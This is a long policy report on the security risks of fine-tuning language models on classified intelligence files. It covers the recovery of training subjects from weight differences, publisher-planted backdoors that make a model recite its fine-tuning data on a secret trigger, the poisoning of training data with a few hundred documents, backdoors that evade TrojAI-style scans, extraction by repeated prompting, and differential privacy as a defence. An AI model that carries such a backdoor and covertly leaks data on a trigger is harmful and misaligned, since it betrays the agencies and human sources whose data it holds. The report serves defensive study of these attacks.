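These experiments used small models and artificial documents, so it isn't obvious that their results carry over to an agency's model. Size alone gives little protection. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights, slightly more than the 30 billion in Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which Scale fine-tunes. The word-probability method did worse on the largest model with its standard settings, but adjusting those settings brought the average back above 4.

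Leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter, doesn't help either. A common kind, LoRA, stores its changes to each large table of weights as two thin tables that are multiplied together. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, which holds 16 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 needs only 128,000, less than 1% as many. Adapters take little computing power to train and are easy to swap. But an adapter is itself the difference between W1 and W0, so a thief doesn't have to subtract. It is also a much smaller file, which makes it easier to steal. The 20 models from which the word-probability method recovered exact facts were all LoRA adapters.

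Mixing ordinary text into the training data helps more. Minder and colleagues added general web text to 40,000 training documents about the invented facts. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces a lot, and with 40,000, no agent did better on average than naming the broad subject. But some models also learned the facts less well, especially the smallest version of Llama, which is a drawback for an agency that is fine-tuning a model to teach it something.

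Diluting the training data with ordinary documents looks like weaker protection now than it did in 2025. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran random web text through both models and counted which words the fine-tuned model most often scored higher as the next word. They tested mixtures with up to two ordinary documents for each specialized one. At every ratio, this method found more relevant words than the activation method, and an AI agent given those words guessed the subject better. An agency could dilute far more heavily, say twenty to one, but it would have to pay for the extra training, and these studies don't show how much of the trace would survive.

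They also took a model that had learned two subjects, cakes and computer code, and separated the subjects by sorting the raised words into groups that tended to rise together. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of the training documents. Real intelligence reports carry their classification and compartment markings in capitals at the top of every page. If an agency forgot to remove these markings before training, its model might leak the names of its compartments, some of which are themselves classified.

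Training on broad data is probably the best protection. The 2025 study found little or no trace in models that developers had trained to chat about any subject, and weaker but still partly readable traces in models adapted to a broad field. The word-probability method identified all four public reasoning datasets in the mixture used to train one model, but these had rigid formats that are easy to recognise. An agency's archive is much more varied, though perhaps less than it seems, because thousands of analysts follow the same style guide.

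A thief might also want to know how much of each type of text the fine-tuning data contained. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated these proportions from the weights before and after fine-tuning, by measuring how strongly sample texts of each type push the weights in the direction they moved. On BERT, an older model for analysing text, the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points per category on average. On GPT-2, which generates text as modern models do, they were off by 10, compared with 15 for guessing equal shares. Both models are tiny by present standards, and the method needs samples from the same source as the training data. A foreign service would have to use imitations. If the method still worked, it would show how an agency divides its effort between, say, China and Iran.

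A foreign service could also build a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that puts a model's activations into words, for the public Nemotron today and use it on a fine-tuned copy it gets hold of later. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such a tool still works on a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model it was built for.

### What the subject gives away without the documents

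None of these methods has recovered an agency's documents, and most aren't designed to. They are best at identifying the general subject of the training data, quite good at recovering details that many documents repeat, and unproven on anything that appears only once. The inspector's original report, a single page in an archive of perhaps millions, would be among the hardest things to recover this way. A thief who wants whole passages would do better to question the model directly, which is the risk in the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data.

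Judging by Scale's description, Defense Llama's changed weights would reveal little that is secret. A foreign service that stole the model and subtracted Llama 3's weights might learn that Scale trained it on military doctrine and the laws of war, which Scale has already disclosed in a press release. Scale's newer model for intelligence writing is riskier because it runs on devices that an enemy could capture in the field. Scale hasn't said what it trained that model on. If the examples were real reports, the comparison could show what they were about.

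ODNI's default rule for models trained on several compartments makes this harder to avoid, because the natural way around the rule is to leave the public model unchanged and train a separate adapter for each compartment, loaded only for people with access. This keeps colleagues from reading each other's secrets, but training an adapter on a single compartment is the kind of narrow fine-tuning that leaves the clearest traces. If the agency trained one on its file about the missile plant, and the plant's security service obtained it, running the model on random news stories might be enough to reveal that the file concerned valves and frost. Only six people knew about the fault, so the service could narrow its search for the source without seeing the report.

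## When the downloaded model has been tampered with

Comparing a stolen fine-tuned model with its public original can show a foreign service what an agency's files are about, but it rarely recovers their wording. A service that published the original could recover much more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that a publisher can prepare an open-weight model so that, after someone else fine-tunes it on private data, the publisher can extract much of that data by querying the fine-tuned model, without needing its weights.

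The preparation plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

### Getting the training data back by asking

Developers usually fine-tune an assistant on pairs of questions and good answers. If an agency wanted a model to summarise agents' reports, each question would be a report and each answer an analyst's summary. Much fine-tuning software, including the popular free library TRL in its default settings, trains the model to predict every word of the question as well as the answer. The model therefore memorises some of the questions, although users rarely see them because it has learned to answer questions instead of reciting them.

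Before release, a dishonest publisher trains the model to recite questions from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction. The model learns this as a general habit that isn't tied to the publisher's own questions. After an agency fine-tunes the model, the model keeps the habit but recites the agency's questions instead. Anyone who types the instruction can then get those questions, which in the summarising example include the quality inspector's report on the valves.

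Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested this on their own copies of four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Nothing in their work suggests that Meta or Alibaba tampered with the real releases. The researchers planted the backdoor, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would. One set of examples contained general instructions and the other added questions about finance. Fewer than 0.3% of these examples had appeared in the data used for the tampering.

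In the realistic version of the test, the attacker knew nothing about the customer's data and had to guess the first words of the questions. At best, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the questions exactly, or about 3,800 out of 5,000. An attacker who knew every first word and how many questions began with it recovered 94.9% from the largest model. The tampering was invisible in ordinary use. The smaller Qwen model scored 71.3% on a general knowledge test both with and without the backdoor.

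Models without a backdoor also leak, but much less. In one comparison on the smaller Qwen model, the secret instruction recovered 39.6% of the questions from the tampered copy and 9.1% from a clean one.

The method recovers only the questions. If an agency trained a model to write reports, the reports would be the answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether a similar backdoor could recover them.

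### Which defences worked

A customer might check for tampering by asking the model to recite its training data and seeing whether it does so suspiciously well. This works if the publisher's trigger is an ordinary sentence, because a request with a similar meaning has the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless trigger instead, a plainly worded request recovered 6.2% of the questions, close to the 4.6% it recovered from a clean model, while the real trigger still recovered 35.9%.

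That result undermines the determination that ODNI's marking rules depend on. A chief AI officer who questioned a tampered model in plain English could honestly but wrongly conclude that it would not reveal its training data.

Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse because the model memorized more of the customer's data. Training a small adapter, compressing the finished model or adding safety training made little difference.

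Leaving the questions out of the training calculation stopped the attack. The model still reads each question but learns to predict only the answer. The average overlap between the model's output and a real question, counting from the first word, fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a clean model trained in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why the attack works, but it also looks like the easiest defence for question-and-answer data. It can't help an agency that trains a model on plain reports to teach it expertise, because the model must then learn to predict every word.

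### Traps in the weights

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes a way to steal training data by editing some of a model's weights so that they store individual examples.

A thief who subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gets only the sum of all the updates made during fine-tuning. But in a simple layer, the update from a single example is a scaled copy of the numbers that represent it. If only one example changes a particular group of weights, the thief can recover that example from the change. Feng and Tramèr therefore built "data traps", which react to very few examples and shut down after capturing one, so that later training doesn't overwrite it.

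They recovered dozens of training examples from two widely used models, one for images and one for text, including a nearly perfect copy of a question about how the date of Easter is determined. These attacks required access to the fine-tuned weights. Without the weights, the researchers could recover examples only from a small, simple image model, using fewer than 10,000 queries. They tested models that sort items into categories, and the tampering made the models somewhat less accurate. Zhang and colleagues extended the threat to modern chat models and showed that an attacker doesn't need the weights.

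Feng and Tramèr also found a weakness in differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one item can affect the model by capping each item's contribution and adding random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Roughly, including one report can make any particular result at most e^ε times more likely, which is a factor of 2.7 when ε = 1 and almost 3,000 when ε = 8. Developers often accept such loose limits because strict ones damage the model, and because they assume that an attacker who sees only the finished model learns far less than the limit allows. With small image models, Feng and Tramèr made certain weights react only to one chosen item, and the leakage came close to the limit. A loose setting therefore offers little assurance if the model's publisher is untrustworthy.

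Differential privacy stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack, even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. But accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to 4.6%, and to between 1.2% and 3.6% at stricter settings. The model was already poor at the task, so this is weak evidence of how much accuracy an agency would lose with other models or tasks.

### What the attacker still needs on an isolated network

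If a company puts its fine-tuned model on a public website, the publisher of the original model can open an account and query the fine-tuned one to exploit a backdoor planted in the original. On an isolated network the publisher can't query the model, so the backdoor is useless to them unless an insider helps, or a copy of the model or one of its answers leaves the network.

An insider needs only an ordinary account and the secret instruction. A security office that reads its logs should notice someone copying thousands of reports this way, because in the realistic test the researchers collected 2,000 answers for each of 50 to 300 possible first words, or at least 100,000 answers. Stealing a few reports would take far fewer. When the researchers used a first word that occurred in the data, the closest of ten answers from the 8-billion-weight Llama model overlapped with a real question by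 about 82% on average. An insider could write down such an answer and carry it home, as Jack Teixeira did with the reports he typed out.

The backdoor would also let the insider bypass the access checks on retrieval, because the model produces the text from its weights and the software never opens a file. ODNI's default rule would block this, so the danger arises when an agency relaxes the rule after tests that a backdoored model can pass.

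A foreign service without an insider might deliver the trigger in a message it expects the NSA to intercept. If an assistant read the message, it might add text from its training data to an analyst's summary. Nobody seems to have tested this. The text would also stay on the isolated network unless someone passed the summary to an ally or a less secret network without noticing the extra sentences.

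The simplest way to get secrets out is through a copy of the model outside the network. An agency might give a copy to an ally or a contractor, or load one on a portable device. Whoever obtains it can ask it 100,000 questions without being logged or monitored by a security office. An ordinary thief couldn't be sure that the model had memorized anything valuable or would recite it, but a dishonest publisher would have trained it to recite what it memorized.

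### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can tamper with a model without being its publisher by planting text in its training data, which is known as data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text this takes. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each written to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

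One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which for the same model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

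Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. In another of their tests, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but only slowly.

Teaching a model to write gibberish is easy, but no one has shown that a few hundred documents could teach it to recite its later training data. The publisher in Zhang and colleagues' experiment controlled the whole process. Sabotage is the more immediate risk for an agency. An agency that fine-tunes on intercepted messages and foreign websites trains on text its targets wrote, and a target who suspects this could easily send 250 poisoned messages. If the poisoning worked, the model might write gibberish whenever a certain phrase came up, or leave valves out of its summaries.

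Agencies that train a model together must also trust one another. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy on its own files and shares only the changed weights. This approach might appeal to allies who can't exchange raw reports. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues showed in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) that one participant could alter the shared weights to increase memorization and then reconstruct up to 71% of the sensitive text in others' data.

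### What scanning can find

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research agency, spent several years studying whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model. In its TrojAI programme, test teams built clean and tampered models, and research groups wrote programs to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches.

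Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has clean ones for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It worked better as models grew, but it takes much more computing power than weight analysis. Large language models also accept so many possible inputs that the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

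The scores depended heavily on how reliable the backdoor was. In a round on language models where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best programs from four teams separated clean from tampered models perfectly. Testers then tried the same four programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. A trigger that works one time in three is still useful to a spy, who can easily ask again.

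TrojAI did not cover language models with more than about 7 billion weights, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion. The language-model round also used backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. A backdoor that makes a model recite its training data has no fixed reply, because its output depends on what the customer trains on later. Before that fine-tuning, a program that searches for a suspicious reply would probably find little.

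Scans can also raise false alarms, because clean models pick up accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that can resemble backdoors. If a scan finds a real backdoor, no method can guarantee its removal. In a 2024 Anthropic study, ordinary safety training left backdoors in place, and provoking the bad behaviour in order to train it away sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better.

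Theoretical work suggests that even better scanners will miss some backdoors. Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries to the model will reveal.

Scanning is still worth doing because it can catch crude backdoors in smaller models and ordinary malicious programs hidden in model files. Researchers have found such programs on public download sites. The TrojAI teams tried their detectors on public models and found no coordinated attacks. That is mildly reassuring, but the detectors would have missed a careful attack.

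### Checking where the model came from

If tests can't show that a model is clean, an agency has to rely on knowing who made it and whether anyone altered it afterwards. A checksum helps detect alterations. It is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, so changing a single weight changes it. The developer can sign the fingerprint with a secret key, and customers can check the signature with the matching public key. Google, Nvidia and others released a free tool for signing models this way in 2025.

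Wen and colleagues' *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper from Feng and Tramèr's with the same main title, recommends that developers publish checksums to make it harder for attackers to upload altered copies of well-known models. Researchers have put a tampered model online under a name almost identical to a real developer's, and the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the model-sharing site Hugging Face that could have let intruders alter other people's models. An impostor can sign files too, so customers also need to know whose key to expect.

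In May 2025 the NSA, with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises organisations to record where training data comes from, verify it with checksums and track changes with digital signatures. These measures would catch one cheap form of poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired web address that once hosted part of a public dataset and puts new content there.

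A signature proves only that the file is the one the developer released. It offers no protection if the developer planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents.

### Keeping Chinese models out

Congress dealt with untrustworthy publishers in its defence law for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025. Section 6604 bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from intelligence agencies' systems and gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write initial standards, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The Pentagon's ban, in section 1532, is much wider, covering AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under those countries' influence. It also binds contractors and allows case-by-case waivers, including for research, according to WilmerHale's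 *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

The NSA, the DIA and the agencies that run spy satellites and interpret their images belong to the Defense Department, so the wider ban applies to them. The CIA is outside the department, and section 6604 seems to leave it free to download other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi. Nothing public suggests that it has done so on classified networks.

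In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the order had already been in force for months and names no other Chinese model. The Pentagon and ODNI are exempt, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*.

Officials' reasons for banning DeepSeek mostly concern its online service, whose servers are in China, where the government can demand the data. That risk doesn't apply to a copy running on an agency's own isolated machines. Officials also warned that the models "may contain malware", but according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the evidence they cited was a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a better argument for a ban,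 because it shows that a publisher could prepare a model to work against whoever fine-tunes it. TrojAI's results show that the customer might not be able to detect the tampering. Neither is evidence that DeepSeek has done this.

The same law orders testing standards for public models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Those standards would apply to American models too, but they would be limited to the tests available.

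A ban is also hard to enforce when one company builds on another's model. The DHS order covers outside products developed with DeepSeek's models, but an agency has to know what a product contains. If an American supplier fine-tuned a Chinese model and didn't mention it, any backdoor in that model could remain in the product. The original publisher could recognise the product more easily. Zhang and colleagues planted a second backdoor that made a model give a preset reply to a preset question. After a customer had fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model, it still gave that reply 99 times out of 100.

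## The Pentagon's 2026 plan to train models on classified data

A ban on Chinese models deals with untrustworthy publishers, but even a trusted American company's model memorizes parts of its training data. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data.

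According to The Decoder, the training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. The Pentagon would start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite pictures, to see how well the models performed before moving to secrets such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. OpenAI and xAI were the likely suppliers because both had recently signed agreements with the department, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

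A company doesn't want to hand over its training methods, and the Pentagon won't hand over its files, so both bring what they have to a guarded data centre. That should limit leaks through the supplier. But owning the data doesn't give the Pentagon control of the trained weights, which may contain the same secrets and fit on a portable drive.

The unclassified trial also seems designed to measure usefulness. Satellite pictures would show little about whether a text model repeats a human source's words. A better trial would hide invented secrets, which researchers call canaries, in the unclassified data and have testers try to extract them from the trained model.

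### Since March

No official has announced that training on classified data has begun, but officials have described the replacement of Claude with several other companies' models. Vincent reported in September that Emil Michael wants more than one supplier because "every month this industry changes".

That policy makes training on classified data more expensive. Staff can replace a model that only reads classified files without losing anything, because the files are stored elsewhere. If they train a model on the archive and a better one appears three months later, they have to train the new one too, and someone must guard or destroy the old copy.

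OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 for classified networks, released through a freedom of information lawsuit, has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The government redacted all the text under the heading. An earlier version defined mission models as ones designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that version was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. "Refinement" might mean training the models to refuse less, as Scale AI did with Defense Llama, or training them on classified data.

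The companies were already due to receive some military knowledge through people and test sets. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed the Pentagon to give them benchmark datasets and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A benchmark is a list of tasks with the right answers, so a company can learn from it which tasks the military hopes to automate. OpenAI's February agreement also provides for company engineers to work inside military commands.

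By contrast, the military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, which arrived in August, keeps users' data in its own environment and does not train on it, Fortune (2026) reported.

A lack of chips may be holding back the plan to train models on classified data. In May, a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips on classified clouds was keeping the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Training a large model takes many such chips at once for days or weeks, so an agency without enough to run a model is unlikely to have any to spare for training.

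### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Israel started earlier. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that kept its call archive on Azure, has trained a language model on intercepted conversations. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (+972 Magazine, 2025) revealed the project, which three Israeli security sources confirmed. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and nobody has established whether the unit uses it.

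The army had set up a team to explore generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline system. Existing models were also poor at the spoken dialects that the unit listens to, because they had been trained on formal Arabic from news and books. The unit had plenty of transcripts of everyday talk, which are scarce on the internet, and after October 2023 it also had reservists from technology companies who knew how to build language models.

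One source said the training text contained 100 billion words of Arabic, only part of which came from surveillance. The Jerusalem Post adds that it included Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects. A security source said even calls with no intelligence value were "gold" for training, such as someone phoning a friend to come outside because they are waiting by the school.

Understanding a dialect is a stronger case for training than any the Pentagon has made in public, because it is a skill that no search tool can supply by retrieving a few passages. Paying volunteers to talk would have kept intercepts out of the model, but a person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, so a thousand volunteers would need about 17 years to produce 100 billion words.

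Revealing an intercepted call would prove that Unit 8200 was listening to that line. If the model repeated a few sentences of a private conversation and they reached one of the speakers, that person would learn which phone to stop using. The method has already leaked without anyone accessing the model. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described it in a public lecture in Tel Aviv and said the aim had been to gather all the Arabic data Israel had ever had.

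Former British and American security officials told the reporters that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries do in bringing AI into intelligence analysis. The Pentagon's plan, if it goes ahead, would narrow that difference.

### What training adds, and who else gets it

American supporters of training argue that it gives a model expertise that retrieval can't. A model trained on twenty years of reports about missile plants might learn that a cancelled winter test, followed by a rush order for seals, usually means managers are hiding a fault. Brandon Stackpole, the Army programme manager who favours fine-tuning on classified libraries, describes three stages of training in his article for AFCEA. The model first learns the military's vocabulary and document formats from unclassified text. It then trains on classified material inside an isolated system, and finally cleared analysts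 correct and rank its answers.

The main objection is that one model would contain information from every compartment. Both Emily Harding's "Catch-22" over how much information to give a model and Brian Raymond's example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the real names of sources in Asia illustrate this danger. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the secrets were unlikely to reach the public because the models would be for military use only. But he said that if the whole department shared one model, people could get information above their clearance.

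Raymond's example is the easiest to deal with. An agency can keep its lists of real names out of the training data, and presumably would, but that wouldn't protect the quality inspector at the hypothetical missile plant, whose report on the leaking valves points to one of six people without naming anyone.

Harding's dilemma can also be partly avoided. Jargon and report style recur across thousands of documents, so a model can learn them from the least sensitive files. Judgement about particular places and sources is harder to teach, because it comes from the files that the fewest people are allowed to read.

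Training separate models for separate classification levels would partly answer Mehta's objection. A model trained only on Secret reports outside any compartment could serve people with a Secret clearance, and ODNI's default marking for its answers would be Secret, which is tolerable. But the model wouldn't enforce need to know, since a supply clerk could ask it about a plant that has nothing to do with supplies. It would also lack information from the compartments, where much of the best intelligence is. Its usefulness would depend on how much of an agency's expertise is in its less secret files, which outsiders can't judge.

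### How a model repeats what it read

Each correction during training makes the word that really came next a little more likely. Over a whole sentence these small changes multiply.

If someone types the first four words of the inspector's report, "The quality inspector says one batch of fuel valves leaks in hard frost," the model has nine left to write. If it gives each correct word a 10% probability, the chance that it writes all nine is one in a billion. If training raises each probability to 50%, the chance is one in 512. At 90% it is 39%, so someone who starts the sentence five times has a 91% chance of seeing the full report at least once.

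In the middle case, a tester who tries the opening once will almost certainly see something else and may wrongly conclude that the model can no longer produce the real sentence. Someone who tries a thousand times has an 86% chance of seeing it at least once, but must then pick it out from hundreds of invented ones. Sentences that recur are a clue.

People can sometimes extract text a model has memorized without knowing how the text begins. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began printing other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI had trained the model to answer politely as an assistant, which hid the memorized text but didn't remove it.

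On a classified network, the person questioning the model would be a colleague with an account. That colleague may be able to guess how a report opens, because intelligence reports follow fixed formats. Someone who has read the less detailed Secret version of the valve report already knows roughly which sentence to begin in a prompt.

### Fifty copies of a phone number

How often a secret appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model will reveal it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this with canaries, which are secrets planted to test for leaks. They inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with some preceding text, between one and fifty times into fine-tuning data that also contained 75,000 ordinary examples. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models, with roughly 1 to 2 billion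 weights each, for three passes through the data. Then they gave each model the text preceding each secret and checked whether it produced the right address or number.

The models almost never leaked secrets that appeared only once or twice in their training data. Google's Gemma 2 leaked 46.9% of secrets that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Meta's Llama 3.2 leaked 16.4% at five copies, 64.4% at ten, and 94.7% at twenty. Gemma 3, a newer Google model, leaked almost none at ten copies and 61.7% at fifty.

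Each group contained different secrets, so some groups might have been easier to memorize. To check, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma 2, varying the number of copies. None were recoverable after one copy, but 36% were after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty.

The dozen later papers that quote the inspector's report put it in the range of repetition where most secrets could be extracted from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Deleting exact copies before training would help with reports that staff filed twice, but it wouldn't catch twelve papers that each describe the valves in slightly different words. The experiment doesn't show whether twelve paraphrases lead to as much memorization as twelve copies. Paraphrases probably do less than copies to make a model memorize the exact sentence, but nearly as much to make it memorize the fact.

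The test differs from an agency's situation in other ways. One of the models' training tasks was to pick personal details out of text, which may have made the models more likely to output such details. Larger models generally memorize more than small ones. The attacker made one direct attempt, or ten random ones, for each secret, and Noor and colleagues warn that a more determined attacker could recover more.

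They also found that statistical tests that were good at telling whether an item had been in the training data were poor at predicting which items the model would output. The best-known of the newer tests did barely better than chance. A chief AI officer who must decide under ODNI's rules whether a model could "reveal or recreate" secrets therefore has to try repeatedly to extract them, and can never be sure those attempts were thorough enough.

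### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces that trial and error with a mathematical limit. Suppose an agency trains one model on its full archive, D, and imagines training another on D′, the same archive without one report. A training method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[method(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[method(D′) is in S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the closer the two sets of probabilities must be. If ε is close to zero, the model comes out almost the same with or without the report, so nobody can learn much about the report from the model. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

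To get this limit, the software scales down any example's change to the weights that exceeds a fixed cap, then adds random noise, scaled to the cap, to each batch's total change. The noise is large enough to hide any single example's effect, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

A spy can use ε to work out how much the model could raise suspicion about a report. Suppose the plant's security service thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain report went into the model, which is odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 2, evidence from the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which would raise the probability to about 7%. A service that already thinks the chance is 50% could reach 88%.

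The limit covers one item, however, and human sources rarely send only one report. If the inspector sends five, and each is a separate item in the training data, the limits add up to a combined ε of 10:

| Reports from the same source | Combined ε | Highest a 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 97% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker will usually fall well short of them. But an upper bound of 99.6% guarantees almost no protection, and it applies to sources who keep producing reports, the people an agency most wants to protect.

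Google's VaultGemma shows how a strict privacy setting can reduce a model's quality. Google released the 1-billion-weight model in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee uses ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, and protects each stretch of 1,024 tokens, or around 750 words. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with openings from its training documents, but rated its quality as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google also warned that if many stretches of text contain the same fact, the model will generally be able to supply it, which is the five-report problem.

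Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma and the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size on the same tasks. At sorting news by topic, VaultGemma got 89% right and Gemma 3 got 90%. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is the task that matters for an intelligence analyst, VaultGemma got 54% and Gemma 3 got 75%.

They also found that VaultGemma's protection does not carry over to new data. When they fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it leaked 45.8% of the secrets that appeared fifty times. The guarantee covers only the text Google trained it on, so an agency that fine-tuned it on the valve reports without further precautions would have no guarantee for those reports.

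Fine-tuning with differential privacy stopped the leaks. At ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any secrets in 9,600 attempts, even secrets that appeared fifty times in the training data. Ten random tries at each secret also extracted none. The combined ε for a secret with fifty copies would be 250, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection, so the noise protected the secrets far better than the formal guarantee implied. Clipping gradients without adding noise was much less reliable. It delayed the leak in Llama 3.2 but made it worse in Gemma 3 at fifty copies.

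How far these results should reassure an agency depends on the attacker. The attacks were simple, and nobody had tampered with the models. Feng and Tramèr's tampered image models leaked close to the theoretical limit, and agencies want a guarantee because a publisher might tamper with a model.

Accuracy on the sentence-judging task fell from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2, from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2, and to 32% for VaultGemma, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give. Larger models may lose less accuracy, and more data helps to reduce the effect of the noise while preserving what the model learns. But both require more computing, which is a problem on a classified network that is short of chips.

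An agency could also protect each source instead of each report, by treating everything derived from one source as a single item and capping its combined influence on training. The combined ε would then stay at 2 however often the inspector wrote. Intelligence agencies are better placed to do this than most, because analysts must list the sources of a derivatively classified document. But the training software would need a table, even if it used only code numbers, linking each report and each later paper to the person behind it, and that table would be one of the agency's most sensitive files.

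### A module for each compartment

If the problem is that one model has learned everything, an agency could instead train many small add-ons and load only those a given analyst is allowed to use. Harding told German that "millions and millions of business people" will face the same problem with lower stakes, and research on this approach is mostly aimed at them.

SecureLLM, which MIT researchers proposed in 2024, gives each closed collection of data its own fine-tuning, and users get only the fine-tunings they have permission for. This is a stronger protection than teaching one model to refuse, because no question can extract a secret from weights that the software never loaded. The researchers tested it on turning plain questions into database queries, including questions that needed two databases at once, on which existing ways of combining fine-tunings failed.

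FlexOlmo, released in 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is closer to a full language model. It is a mixture of experts, which contains several sub-networks and a router that decides how much each contributes to the next word. All data owners start from the same public expert, and each trains another expert on its private files without sharing them. The experts can then be combined without joint training, and owners can withdraw their experts at any time. In tests with seven collections standing in for private data, the combined model, with up to 37 billion weights, did better than the separate experts and came close to a model trained on all the data together.

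In 2025, researchers at Oracle named a related idea "permissioned models" and compared several ways of using adapters. Training one adapter for each collection is simple, but it doesn't settle what to do for someone who may see several. Merging that person's adapters in software takes little compute but tends to blur what each had learned. The organisation can instead train a new adapter for every combination of permissions, but thirty compartments allow more than a billion combinations. An agency would need adapters only for the combinations its users actually hold, but with 10,000 users that could still be thousands, each needing retraining whenever the archive changes.

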